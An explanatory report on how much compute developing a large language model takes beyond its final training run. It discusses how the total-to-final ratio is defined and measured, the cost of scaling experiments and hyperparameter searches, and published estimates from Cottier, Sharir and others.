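# Total compute budgets and final training runs: how much extra compute developing a large language model takes

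## What the ratio measures

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means feeding the network trillions of word fragments (tokens) and correcting the parameters a little after each batch. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) weeks or months. The final training run produces the released version. Developers also use computing power, or compute, for small tests, tuning, failed runs and discarded models, and this development compute often exceeds the compute used in the final run.

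How much the total exceeds the final run matters in practice, because a group that budgets for the final run alone will run short. A competitor who already knows what works, however, could repeat a result for a fraction of the original cost, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Published estimates of the total range from about 1.5 to about 40 times the final run. Some projects do differ that much, but researchers have also counted different things and used different units.

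Most developers publish nothing that would settle it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, reviewed the environmental figures for Meta's Llama models and the earlier OLMo models, among others, and found that they stopped at the final training run. The report on DeepMind's Gopher model goes into detail about the compute spent on evaluation, yet omits "compute arising from development, pre-emption, or other sources of inefficiency", a line that López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, quote. (Pre-emption is what happens when a more urgent job takes over the machines.)

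### The final run and everything around it

A released model usually comes out of a chain of training runs, so the word "run" is slightly misleading. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, is typical. Its training starts with pretraining on a very large body of general text, followed by mid-training on curated data and a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training comes next, and consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation (which pushes the model towards the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. All of these stages change the parameters of the released model, so they all belong to the final training run. Denain and Wu use the same definition, and where a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned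 version of it, they count the base once.

Development compute is the part of the total budget not used for the final training run. Much of it goes to small-scale tests, including scaling-law experiments, in which developers train a series of small models to predict how a much larger one will perform. Some goes to tuning hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not adjust. Some also goes to ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to measure what it contributed.

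The French laboratory Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues unusually good access by sharing its logs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. They sorted the compute into debugging, failed runs, design and tuning, final training, and a last group of ablations and safety analyses. The sorting required judgement. They classed a run as failed only if it performed so poorly that the team did not use it to choose hyperparameters, and they counted runs that explored ideas Kyutai later dropped as design. They also distinguish research, which is open-ended experimentation with architectures and methods, from development, which is the more orderly hyperparameter searches and scaling-law experiments that prepare for a final run. In this report, "development compute" includes both.

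Evaluation is harder to classify because developers test a model during training as well as after it. In the Moshi logs, validation and evaluation inside the runs took up 10% of the compute. Measuring a run by its GPU time includes this testing in the run where it happened, whether final or experimental, but calculating the training arithmetic from the model's size leaves it out.

### The ratio and the final share

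The total-to-final ratio, K, is total compute divided by the compute of the final training run:

K = (final run + development) / final run

The final share is the same information as a percentage: 100 divided by K.

| K | Final share | Development share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

If a developer reports that experiments used as much compute as the final run, K is 2, not 1, because the total includes the final run. When the development share is already high, a small increase in it raises K a lot. Morrison and colleagues describe a rise in the development share from about 50% in their earlier work to 82.2% for Olmo 3 as an increase of roughly 65%, which is correct for the share. Over the same change, however, K rose from about 2 to 5.6, and the development compute per unit of final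 training compute rose from about 1 to 4.6. Errors in the share are magnified in the same way. Estimating the final run's share at 4% when it is really 5% gives a K of 25 instead of 20, while a one-point error around 50% barely changes K.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and money

K has no unit, but the quantities that go into it do, and the choice changes the answer.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Researchers estimate the FLOP of a training run in two ways. For a standard language model, they can multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. They can also multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the job achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for that research group's database of models, gives the example of an image model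 that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 days of V100 processor time. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%.

A GPU-hour is one processor in use, or reserved, for an hour. Eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours, regardless of how heavily they are used. Project logs usually record GPU-hours, and the unit works well when all the machines are alike, as they were for Moshi. Company accounts record spending, which is GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly price. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for the chips in their estimates.

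K is the same in money as in GPU-hours if a developer pays the same hourly price for all its compute. K in FLOP matches them only if the final run and the experiments use their chips equally well, and Denain and Wu warn that they generally do not. Experiments leave hardware idle through waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging, whereas engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final run.

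Suppose a developer spends $100, of which $10 goes to the final run and $90 to experiments, all on the same kind of chip at the same price. In money the final share is 10% and K is 10. Now suppose the final run achieves 40% utilisation and the experiments 20%. The final run performs 10 × 0.4 = 4 units of computation, and the experiments perform 90 × 0.2 = 18. The final run is then 4 out of 22, or about 18% of the FLOP, and K is 5.5. Nothing about the project has changed. More generally:

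K in FLOP = 1 + (K in money − 1) × (utilisation of experiments / utilisation of final run)

K in money should usually overstate K in FLOP, but reinforcement learning can reverse this. In that stage the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and generating them uses the chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and considerably less for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs doing the learning step sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the GPUs that generated answers. If a final run consisted mostly of reinforcement learning and averaged 10% utilisation while the experiments averaged 20%, a K of 10 in money would become 19 in FLOP.

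The ratio also depends on whether GPU-hours are taken from logs or invoices. López-Rauhut and colleagues multiply the duration of each run by the number of GPUs it used, which leaves out the time GPUs sit idle between runs. A company that rents a cluster by the month pays for that idle time too, so ratios based on invoices will tend to be higher than ratios based on logs, even for the same project.

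Some authors count energy instead. This makes little difference for Olmo 3, where development accounts for 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of GPU energy, giving a K of 5.6 and 5.2 respectively. The choice between the two measures matters less than utilisation.

### Where a project begins and ends

K also depends on the project boundary, the rule for which experiments count toward a given model. The choice of boundary can change K more than any choice of unit.

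K depends on whether the final runs counted are those of one model or a whole family. Morrison and colleagues get 5.6 for Olmo 3 by dividing the compute of the whole project, 8.3 million GPU-hours, by that of the final runs of all its variants, 1.5 million. Dividing by the final run of the larger reasoning model alone would give 6.8, and using only the smaller reasoning model would give about 32. That last figure isn't a reasonable estimate, but it shows what can happen when a developer trains several models and an outsider knows the final compute of only one. The group's earlier paper, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), has a milder version of this problem. It groups development runs by model size, with one group for all models under a billion parameters, but developers often use experiments on a small model to set the recipe for a bigger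 one.

The choice of which stages to include matters about as much. In pretraining alone, development took 68.5% of the Olmo 3 GPU-hours, for a K of about 3.2. In every post-training stage, development took more than 91%, for a K above 11. These stages are small next to pretraining, but the developers tried so many versions of them that including them raises K for the whole project to 5.6. A K for pretraining alone and a K for the full chain measure different things, so it makes little sense to compare them to judge which team was more careful.

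Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes, could reasonably be counted as part of development, as part of the final run, or not at all. Morrison and colleagues report it separately. They generated theirs on a different supercomputer, using about 4.9 million hours on AMD MI250X processors, which are not comparable with hours on the Nvidia H100s that did the training. Their emissions figures put all of this work on one scale, which allows a rough comparison. From the same records, K by emissions is 5.3 without synthetic data, 6.3 if the data is counted as development, and 3.1 if it is treated as an ingredient of the final model and added to the final run.

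Inherited work lowers K and is the hardest factor to see. Suppose a team takes an existing model whose training used 100 units of compute, spends 45 units on experiments and fine-tunes the model with 5. If the team counts only its own work, K is 50 / 5 = 10. If it counts the old model's training as part of the final chain, K is 150 / 105, or about 1.4. Epoch AI's database includes the pretraining of base models in a model's training compute, which is right for its purpose, but its figures need care when used as the denominator of K. A team may also inherit working code, a tested data mixture and good hyperparameters from its last model. Its K is then low partly because an earlier project ran the experiments, and the new project's records will not include that compute.

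The cutoff date for counting compute makes a smaller difference. Morrison and colleagues define development as work that precedes the final runs. López-Rauhut and colleagues also count the ablations and safety analyses that Kyutai ran to validate its design choices, write its paper and prepare the release. These used 11% of Moshi's total compute, so leaving them out would cut K by 11%.

The compute thresholds in EU and California rules cover the final training run and some related work, but leave out most development compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. They ask developers to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even samples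 that are later discarded. They exempt evaluations, failed synthetic-data experiments and exploratory research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention experiments.

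### A project's ratio and a company's ratio

Commercial developers rarely publish their compute logs, so outsiders rely on spending figures. These can be used to estimate company R&D compute, which is everything a company spends on compute for research and training over some period, across all its models and including work that never leads to a release. Dividing that by the cost of the final runs of the models it released gives a ratio that looks just like K for a project. Epoch AI used this method for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports gave separate amounts for training and research, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how it distinguished the two, so Epoch AI added them together.

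The pool is wider than any single project's because it includes basic research, models the company abandoned, and experiments that several later models will share. There is no principled way to divide these among the products. Timing makes the mismatch worse, because a company runs experiments months before the model they serve comes out. One year's spending therefore partly belongs to next year's models, which raises the ratio when spending is growing fast. Denain and Wu try to correct for the delay by matching each spending period with the models released in a window that starts and ends one quarter later. That helps with the final runs, but less with research that takes a year or more to reach a product.

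A company's ratio therefore doesn't indicate how much compute it would need to develop one more model, and neither does the size of its latest final run. For example, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. It estimates that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

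## What preliminary experiments do and how their cost adds up

Before starting a final run, a developer has to decide which text to train on and in what proportions, what shape the network should have and how fast it should learn. Theory answers few of these questions, so developers train small models, compare them and use the best settings in a larger run. Each small run takes little compute, but testing every combination of eight learning rates and eight batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes between updates) takes 64 runs, and repeating runs to average out random variation takes more.

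### Adding up the runs

If a project makes n₁ experimental runs that each cost a fraction f₁ of the final run, n₂ runs that each cost f₂, and so on, then

K = 1 + (n₁ × f₁ + n₂ × f₂ + …) + F

The 1 is the final run itself, and F is the compute lost in failed large runs, also as a fraction of the final run. Here is an invented but plausible project:

| Runs | Number | Cost of each | Added to K | K so far |
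| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final run | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tiny tests | 300 | 1/1,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Medium tests | 20 | 1/100 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Large trials | 5 | 1/10 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Full-size run aborted halfway | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The five large trials and the aborted run use two thirds of the development compute, and the other 320 runs share the remaining third. The aborted run alone costs as much as 500 tiny tests. Doubling the number of tiny tests would raise K from 2.5 to 2.8, while a second aborted run would raise it to 3.0. (An interrupted run isn't always a total loss. If the engineers restart from a saved copy of the model, only the work done since that copy belongs in F.)

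How large a model a developer can train with a given fraction of the compute depends on how much text it is trained on, since training compute grows with both parameters and tokens. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study trained more than 400 models and concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the study's stated parameter counts differ from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%, but that the 20-to-1 rule holds with either set of counts. Developers can now use the rule without repeating the expensive training runs behind it.

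If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. For a final model with 32 billion parameters, a test using 1/1,000 of the compute would therefore train a model with about 1 billion parameters, a test using 1/100 about 3 billion, and a test using 1/10 about 10 billion. A 10-billion-parameter model is itself substantial, so a handful of tests at that size can dominate a compute budget.

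If a developer doubles the size of the final run but keeps its experiments the same size, every fraction in the formula halves, and K in the example falls from 2.5 to 1.75. This reduction is possible only if small tests remain informative about the larger model.

### Finding settings on a small model

The learning rate controls how far each correction moves the parameters. If it is too high, training can diverge, meaning the model's errors grow instead of shrinking. If it is too low, training wastes compute. The best value normally changes with the size of the model, so copying it from a small model to a larger one is risky. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as they widened its layers from 256 to 8,192 units.

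The Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, is a set of scaling rules that adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width, so that a training step changes a wide layer's behaviour about as much as a narrow one's. For hidden layers trained with the widely used Adam method, this means dividing the learning rate by the width. The best settings then stay roughly the same as the model widens, so a developer can search for them on a narrow model and copy them to a wider one.

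Yang and colleagues tried this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They searched for settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, so it would add 0.07 to K. The resulting model did better overall than OpenAI's published model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. Tuning may not explain all of the improvement, since the new model also used a different form of attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another) and higher numerical precision.

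The share can be much higher than 7%. For BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters, the same method involved trying 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter model, which took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. That would add 1.0 to K, although the same search was also used for a smaller BERT model. The compute needed for the search depends mainly on the small model, which doesn't have to grow with the large one.

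Proving that the method works took far more compute than using it. Yang and colleagues pretrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model twice, once with their own settings and once with OpenAI's for comparison. Later projects can use the rules and code without repeating that work, and can reuse one set of tuned settings across a family of models. They may have to search for settings again if the data or task is different. Settings that limit overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer reliably, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as model size.

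The Chinese company StepFun tried to do away with the search altogether. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 processors. From the results they derived two formulas, together called Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. Batch size is also measured in tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out of the fit and tested the formulas on it by training 120 models with different settings. The error of a model with the formulas' settings was within 0.1% of the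 best they found. A developer that trained 120 full-size models to find these settings and released the best one would have a K of at least 120, whereas one that used the formulas would use no extra compute to choose them.

StepFun's Step Law study was a large project in itself. The final runs of Olmo 3 took 1.5 million GPU-hours on H100s, which are similar to the GPUs StepFun used, so counting the study toward a project of that size would add roughly two thirds to its K. Other labs can use the formula without repeating the study, but the dense models behind it had at most 1 billion parameters, and a lab building one a hundred times larger would be wise to check it. μP and Step Law can be used together. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that μP describes how the best learning rate behaves as width changes and the amount of data stays fixed, while Step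 Law adds the effect of the data.

### Choosing data and forecasting results

Developers have no formula for identifying the best training data, so they have to train models on the candidate datasets. They usually never learn whether a dataset they rejected would have done better at full size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points each, for a total of 1,050 models. They then checked how often the dataset that did best with small models also did best at 1 billion parameters.

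Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. Because this study scaled training tokens in proportion to parameters, each of those runs takes about 1/44 of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Screening all 25 datasets this way would therefore add about 0.6 to K, compared with nearly 25 for trying every one at full size. About one choice in five would be wrong, though a mistake matters little when the two datasets are nearly equal.

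How developers score small models can matter more than the models' size. Small models fail many test questions, which makes their scores uninformative. Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing it. Using measures of this kind, they could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several well-known benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute. At 0.01% each, 25 candidates would add 0.0025 to K. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from a series of model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

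The 75 full-length runs at 1 billion parameters took about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP by the usual calculation, not counting the smaller runs. The team released the models and the data, so other researchers can test new prediction methods without training anything, though a developer with a new dataset still needs its own small runs.

To predict how good the final model will be, which ranking options doesn't show, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) use a "model ladder", a series of small models with the same architecture and data as the planned one. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 such models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size. They fitted one curve that predicts a model's error on a benchmark's correct answers from its size and amount of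 training data, and a second, S-shaped curve that converts this error into accuracy. They then used the curves to forecast the results of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The forecasts were within two percentage points for both models on four of the eight benchmarks. The average error across all eight was about four points, which is too large to decide between close options. The ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, equal to 3.2% of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.3% of that used for the 13-billion-parameter model, and less than 1% of the two combined. Bhagia and colleagues later used the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model. Its compute was equal to 0.45% of that model's, but the errors were larger.

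Another project can use the same method, but it needs to train its own ladder unless it uses the same architecture and data. Comparing recipes also takes more compute. If a team trained a full ladder for each of ten data mixtures before training the 7-billion-parameter model, the ladders would add 0.32 to K, instead of the 0.03 that one ladder adds.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning recipes. They found that performance under stable recipes follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, which let them predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. They tested their preferred recipe, ScaleRL, in a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Later developers can copy the recipe, but they need new runs to find the curve for a new model and set of tasks.

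### What a new idea costs

All of these methods help a developer choose among known options. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop those options. He listed 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute used in its experiments.

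Many of these innovations took very little compute. The 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. FlashAttention, a faster way of performing one of the transformer's main operations, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. But among the innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

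These figures understate the compute that inventors used, because they leave out failed ideas, unpublished exploration and, in many cases, later tests of whether an idea still helps at large scale. Barnett therefore treats them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, which might have been less. In the additive formula, the missing compute could exceed the compute counted, because a developer with one successful idea may have tested many unsuccessful ones.

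Someone who adopts the idea doesn't have to spend any of this compute. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and even that may be an overestimate, since companies tend to cite their own work.

### Where cheap tests fail

Some abilities don't show up in small models. If a benchmark asks the model to answer with a letter from A to D, models with fewer than several billion parameters mostly guess, so a developer learns nothing by comparing them. Bhagia and colleagues avoided this by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. Changing the score doesn't always help. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson and colleagues got useful comparisons only from partly trained copies of the full-size models. Even at 1 billion parameters, chance could move results on some datasets by about two percentage points, so detecting a smaller improvement takes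 repeated runs.

Training can also fail in ways that don't show up until the large run. When Yang and colleagues trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model with settings from the small one, it diverged repeatedly because of numerical problems, and they had to switch to higher precision. The small model had given them a good learning rate but no sign of these problems. Testing methods for dividing work among many processors may take very little computation, but it does require the processors. Barnett counted nine innovations with negligible FLOP. One was ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training data structures over many GPUs, whose developers used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. Tests like these add very little to the FLOP total, but reserving the machines adds to the GPU-hours and the bill.

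Small-scale experiments are weaker evidence when the architecture is new. The model ladder works because the small models share the large one's design, and μP's rules are derived from how particular kinds of layers behave. Yang and colleagues found in their experiments that settings carried over to deeper networks when a normalisation step came before each block of layers, but not when it came after. A developer who departs further from familiar designs has to train models at several sizes, including some large ones, to find out which rules still hold. The runs that use a tenth of the final run's compute are for this purpose. Skipping them saves compute but risks a failed full-size run.

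Post-training starts from the finished base model, so developers who want a trustworthy comparison often have to use the full-size model. A smaller base may respond differently to the same examples, or it may be unable to solve the tasks that the large model will practise in reinforcement learning and so get no useful feedback. Suppose post-training takes 5% of the final run's compute. Each discarded full-size attempt then adds 0.05 to K, and 20 of them add 1.0, as much as the whole final run. The need for full-size attempts helps explain why development took a much larger share of the compute in Olmo 3's post-training than in its pretraining.

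### Better selection of experiments

The arithmetic so far is for a fixed list of experiments, but a researcher who picks informative ones and recognises early when an idea won't work needs fewer. AI systems have recently become good at this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as improving the data or training of a small language model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made little difference.

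They compared each AI system with the best human attempt at the task by how much compute each needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the result after the full 40 hours has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

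If the developers of Olmo 3 had needed 2.3 times less compute for every experiment, K would have fallen from 5.6 to 3.0. A real project would probably gain less. The benchmark's tasks fit on one processor and have a fast, reliable score, which large-scale research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. Four tasks are too few to estimate the size of that drop precisely. Unlike the strongest human participants, the models also seldom repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck.

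Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is less favourable to AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written proposals with the work researchers later published, and found that the proposals matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. Both studies measure agreement with human researchers, so they could penalise a good idea that people had overlooked.

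Even a large gain in efficiency wouldn't necessarily lower K. A developer could use it to get the same model with fewer experiments, or keep the same compute budget and look for a better model. The second option becomes more attractive as later experiments become more useful, and the benchmark shows signs of that. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of the runs by Fable 5.1 were still improving, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

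Successful experiments can also shrink the final run. Suppose a project uses 4 units of compute for development and 1 for the final run, so K is 5. If better-chosen experiments lead to a recipe that gives the same quality with half the training, the final run falls to 0.5 units and the total falls from 5 to 4.5, but K rises to 9.

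## Expert judgement: the estimate of about three times the final run

In 2022, outsiders rarely had a list of a developer's experiments to add up, so they had to ask people who had built large models, or guess. Ben Cottier did some of both in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series on how other developers caught up with GPT-3. He wanted to know who could afford to build a similar model, so he needed the cost of a whole project. He multiplied the cost of the final run by K, a factor he defined to cover experiments, tests, failed runs and evaluation of the finished model.

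His central estimate for K was 3, and he thought there was a 90% chance that the true value lay between 2 and 5.

### Where the number came from

Cottier based his estimate on his own intuition and the opinion of one unnamed researcher at an industry lab who had worked with large language models. The researcher thought preliminary work almost certainly takes at least half of the total compute, which makes K at least 2. For a team learning to develop such a model from scratch, he or she wouldn't have been shocked if preliminary work took ten times as much compute as the final run, though it might take less.

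Cottier thought these two figures described different kinds of developer. An even split seemed feasible for a top lab, while the tenfold figure might fit amateurs who had never trained a model with billions of parameters. Because he was estimating costs for OpenAI and Meta, he leaned towards the even split and set his lower bound at 2. He knew of only one project with a lower K, GPT-NeoX-20B at about 1.5, and one of its developers told him it was exceptional.

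For the upper bound he chose 5, which is roughly halfway between 2 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. The exact midpoint is the square root of 2 × 10, or about 4.5. He chose 3 as the central estimate in the same way, since the midpoint between 2 and 5 is the square root of 2 × 5, or about 3.2.

A logarithmic scale is sensible for a ratio because it treats an estimate that is twice too high and one that is twice too low as equally wrong. The choice affects the answer, since ordinary averages would have given an upper bound of 6 and a centre of 4. Strictly speaking, the tenfold figure corresponds to a K of 11, but this makes almost no difference because the square root of 2 × 11 is 4.7, which still rounds to 5.

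### The totals for GPT-3 and OPT-175B

Cottier applied the multiplier to GPT-3 and to OPT-175B, which Meta built in 2022 to replicate GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and that its total compute cost $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). For OPT-175B, he estimated $1.7 million for the final run ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) and $6 million in total ($4 million to $10 million).

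Dividing the totals by the final runs gives 4.1 for GPT-3 and 3.5 for OPT-175B, not 3. Cottier used the same multiplier for both projects, so these ratios are not separate findings about them. The ratios differ from 3 because the calculation multiplies uncertain quantities. A cost can't fall below zero but can turn out several times higher than expected, so its distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the average above the median.

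His published intervals are enough to reproduce the totals. Suppose that the cost of the final run and K both follow log-normal distributions, which look like ordinary bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and that 90% of each distribution lies within his interval:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central estimate of the final run | $12M | $1.7M |
| Three times that | $36M | $5.1M |
| Median final run × median K | $40.6M | $5.9M |
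| Average final run × average K | $49.8M | $6.2M |
| Total Cottier published | $49M | $6M |

The same calculation gives 90% intervals of $14 million to $116 million for GPT-3 and $3.5 million to $9.7 million for OPT-175B, both close to the published ones. For GPT-3, most of the gap between $36 million and $49 million comes from averaging skewed distributions. The rest comes from the intervals' midpoints on a logarithmic scale being slightly above the central estimates. For OPT-175B, whose final cost was less uncertain, the midpoints explain more of the gap than the averaging does. The median K is still about 3.2 for both models.

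Cottier assumed a ratio in order to calculate the $49 million, so that figure isn't evidence about GPT-3's ratio. The cost of GPT-3's final run contributed more uncertainty to the total than K did. The top of his interval for that cost is 6.6 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for K.

Using one multiplier for both projects is also questionable, since OpenAI had to work out a recipe and Meta could read about it. Elsewhere in the series, Cottier estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters saves a replicator about 8% of the total compute (90% interval 1% to 20%). If K would otherwise be 3, this saving lowers it to about 2.8. He attributed most of the roughly sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run to better GPUs.

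### An earlier estimate for T5

Sharir, Peleg and Shoham of AI21 Labs had made a similar estimate in *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) for T5, a Google language model whose largest version had 11 billion parameters. They used information Google had released to work out that one training run of that version cost "well above" $1.3 million at list prices. They assumed that Google had trained the large model two or three times and small ones hundreds of times, and concluded that the whole project may have cost $10 million.

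Their estimate implies a K below 7.7, because a run cost more than $1.3 million. At $2 million a run, for example, K would be 5, the top of Cottier's later interval.

Their assumptions can be split in the same way as the experiments in the previous section. Two or three large runs at $1.3 million each would cost $2.6 million to $3.9 million, leaving $6.1 million to $7.4 million for the small runs. At 300 small runs, each would cost a little over $20,000, or less than 2% of a large run. The repeated large runs alone bring K to 2 or 3, and the small runs account for the rest. Sharir and his co-authors didn't know how many runs of either kind there were, and warned that their dollar figures had substantial error bars.

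The same paper gives a much higher ratio, 20, for smaller models. Using AI21's internal data, it estimates that one training run of a 110-million-parameter BERT model costs $2,500 and that the full cost, with tuning and repeated runs, is up to $50,000. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures are $80,000 and $1.6 million. The ratio is 20 because Sharir and colleagues assumed ten full-size runs of each of two configurations. They called this a somewhat modest upper bound.

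They didn't apply the figure of 20 to T5, where 20 runs of the large model would have cost at least $26 million. At that price, a developer will do most of its testing on smaller models, so a ratio based on BERT-sized projects is a poor guide to larger ones.

### A lower multiplier in 2024

Cottier returned to the question with a group from Epoch AI and Stanford. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4 for K, with a median of 2.2. This time they had some published figures to work from:

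| Evidence | What it compares | Implied K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | FLOP for the smaller versions and for the largest | At least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | Experimentation and training, in a ratio of 1 to 2 | About 1.5 |
| OPT-175B | Cost of the project and of the largest run | About 2 |
| BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model | Compute for the smaller models and for the largest | About 2.7 |

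The GPT-3 figure is a minimum because it leaves out failed runs and all experiments other than the smaller versions that OpenAI described. Training those smaller versions took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for the largest. Cottier and colleagues thought the true ratio was almost certainly higher, and gave more weight to the other three cases.

Those cases don't all measure K. The Meta ratio covers AI work across the company rather than one language model, and its "training" category includes further hyperparameter tuning and retraining, some of which would count as development here. For BLOOM, the 63% of compute that went to smaller models counts as development only if the project is defined so that those models are preparation for the largest one. If they are counted as finished models, their training belongs with the final runs and K is lower.

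As in 2022, the upper bound was a judgement. Cottier and colleagues thought a developer might need several large experiments before the final run, so they set the bound at 4. They chose a median near 2 because the cases they trusted most were close to it.

The OPT-175B figure also provides a check on the 2022 estimate. Meta's developers put the total at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run, which Cottier and colleagues took to mean a K of about 2. Judging by the training logbook, the final run cost $1.98 million, so the total would be about $4 million, at the bottom of Cottier's earlier interval of $4 million to $10 million.

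The two sets of estimates aren't independent, since Cottier worked on both. The 2024 study also counts fine-tuning as development compute, not as part of the final run. Where post-training is counted hardly matters for GPT-3, but it could change K considerably for a recent model with a long reinforcement learning stage.

### The same multiplier with different prices

Cottier and colleagues applied their multiplier to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimated that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, and that hardware for its entire development cost $90 million. The $90 million figure, like the $49 million for GPT-3 two years earlier, depends on an assumed ratio.

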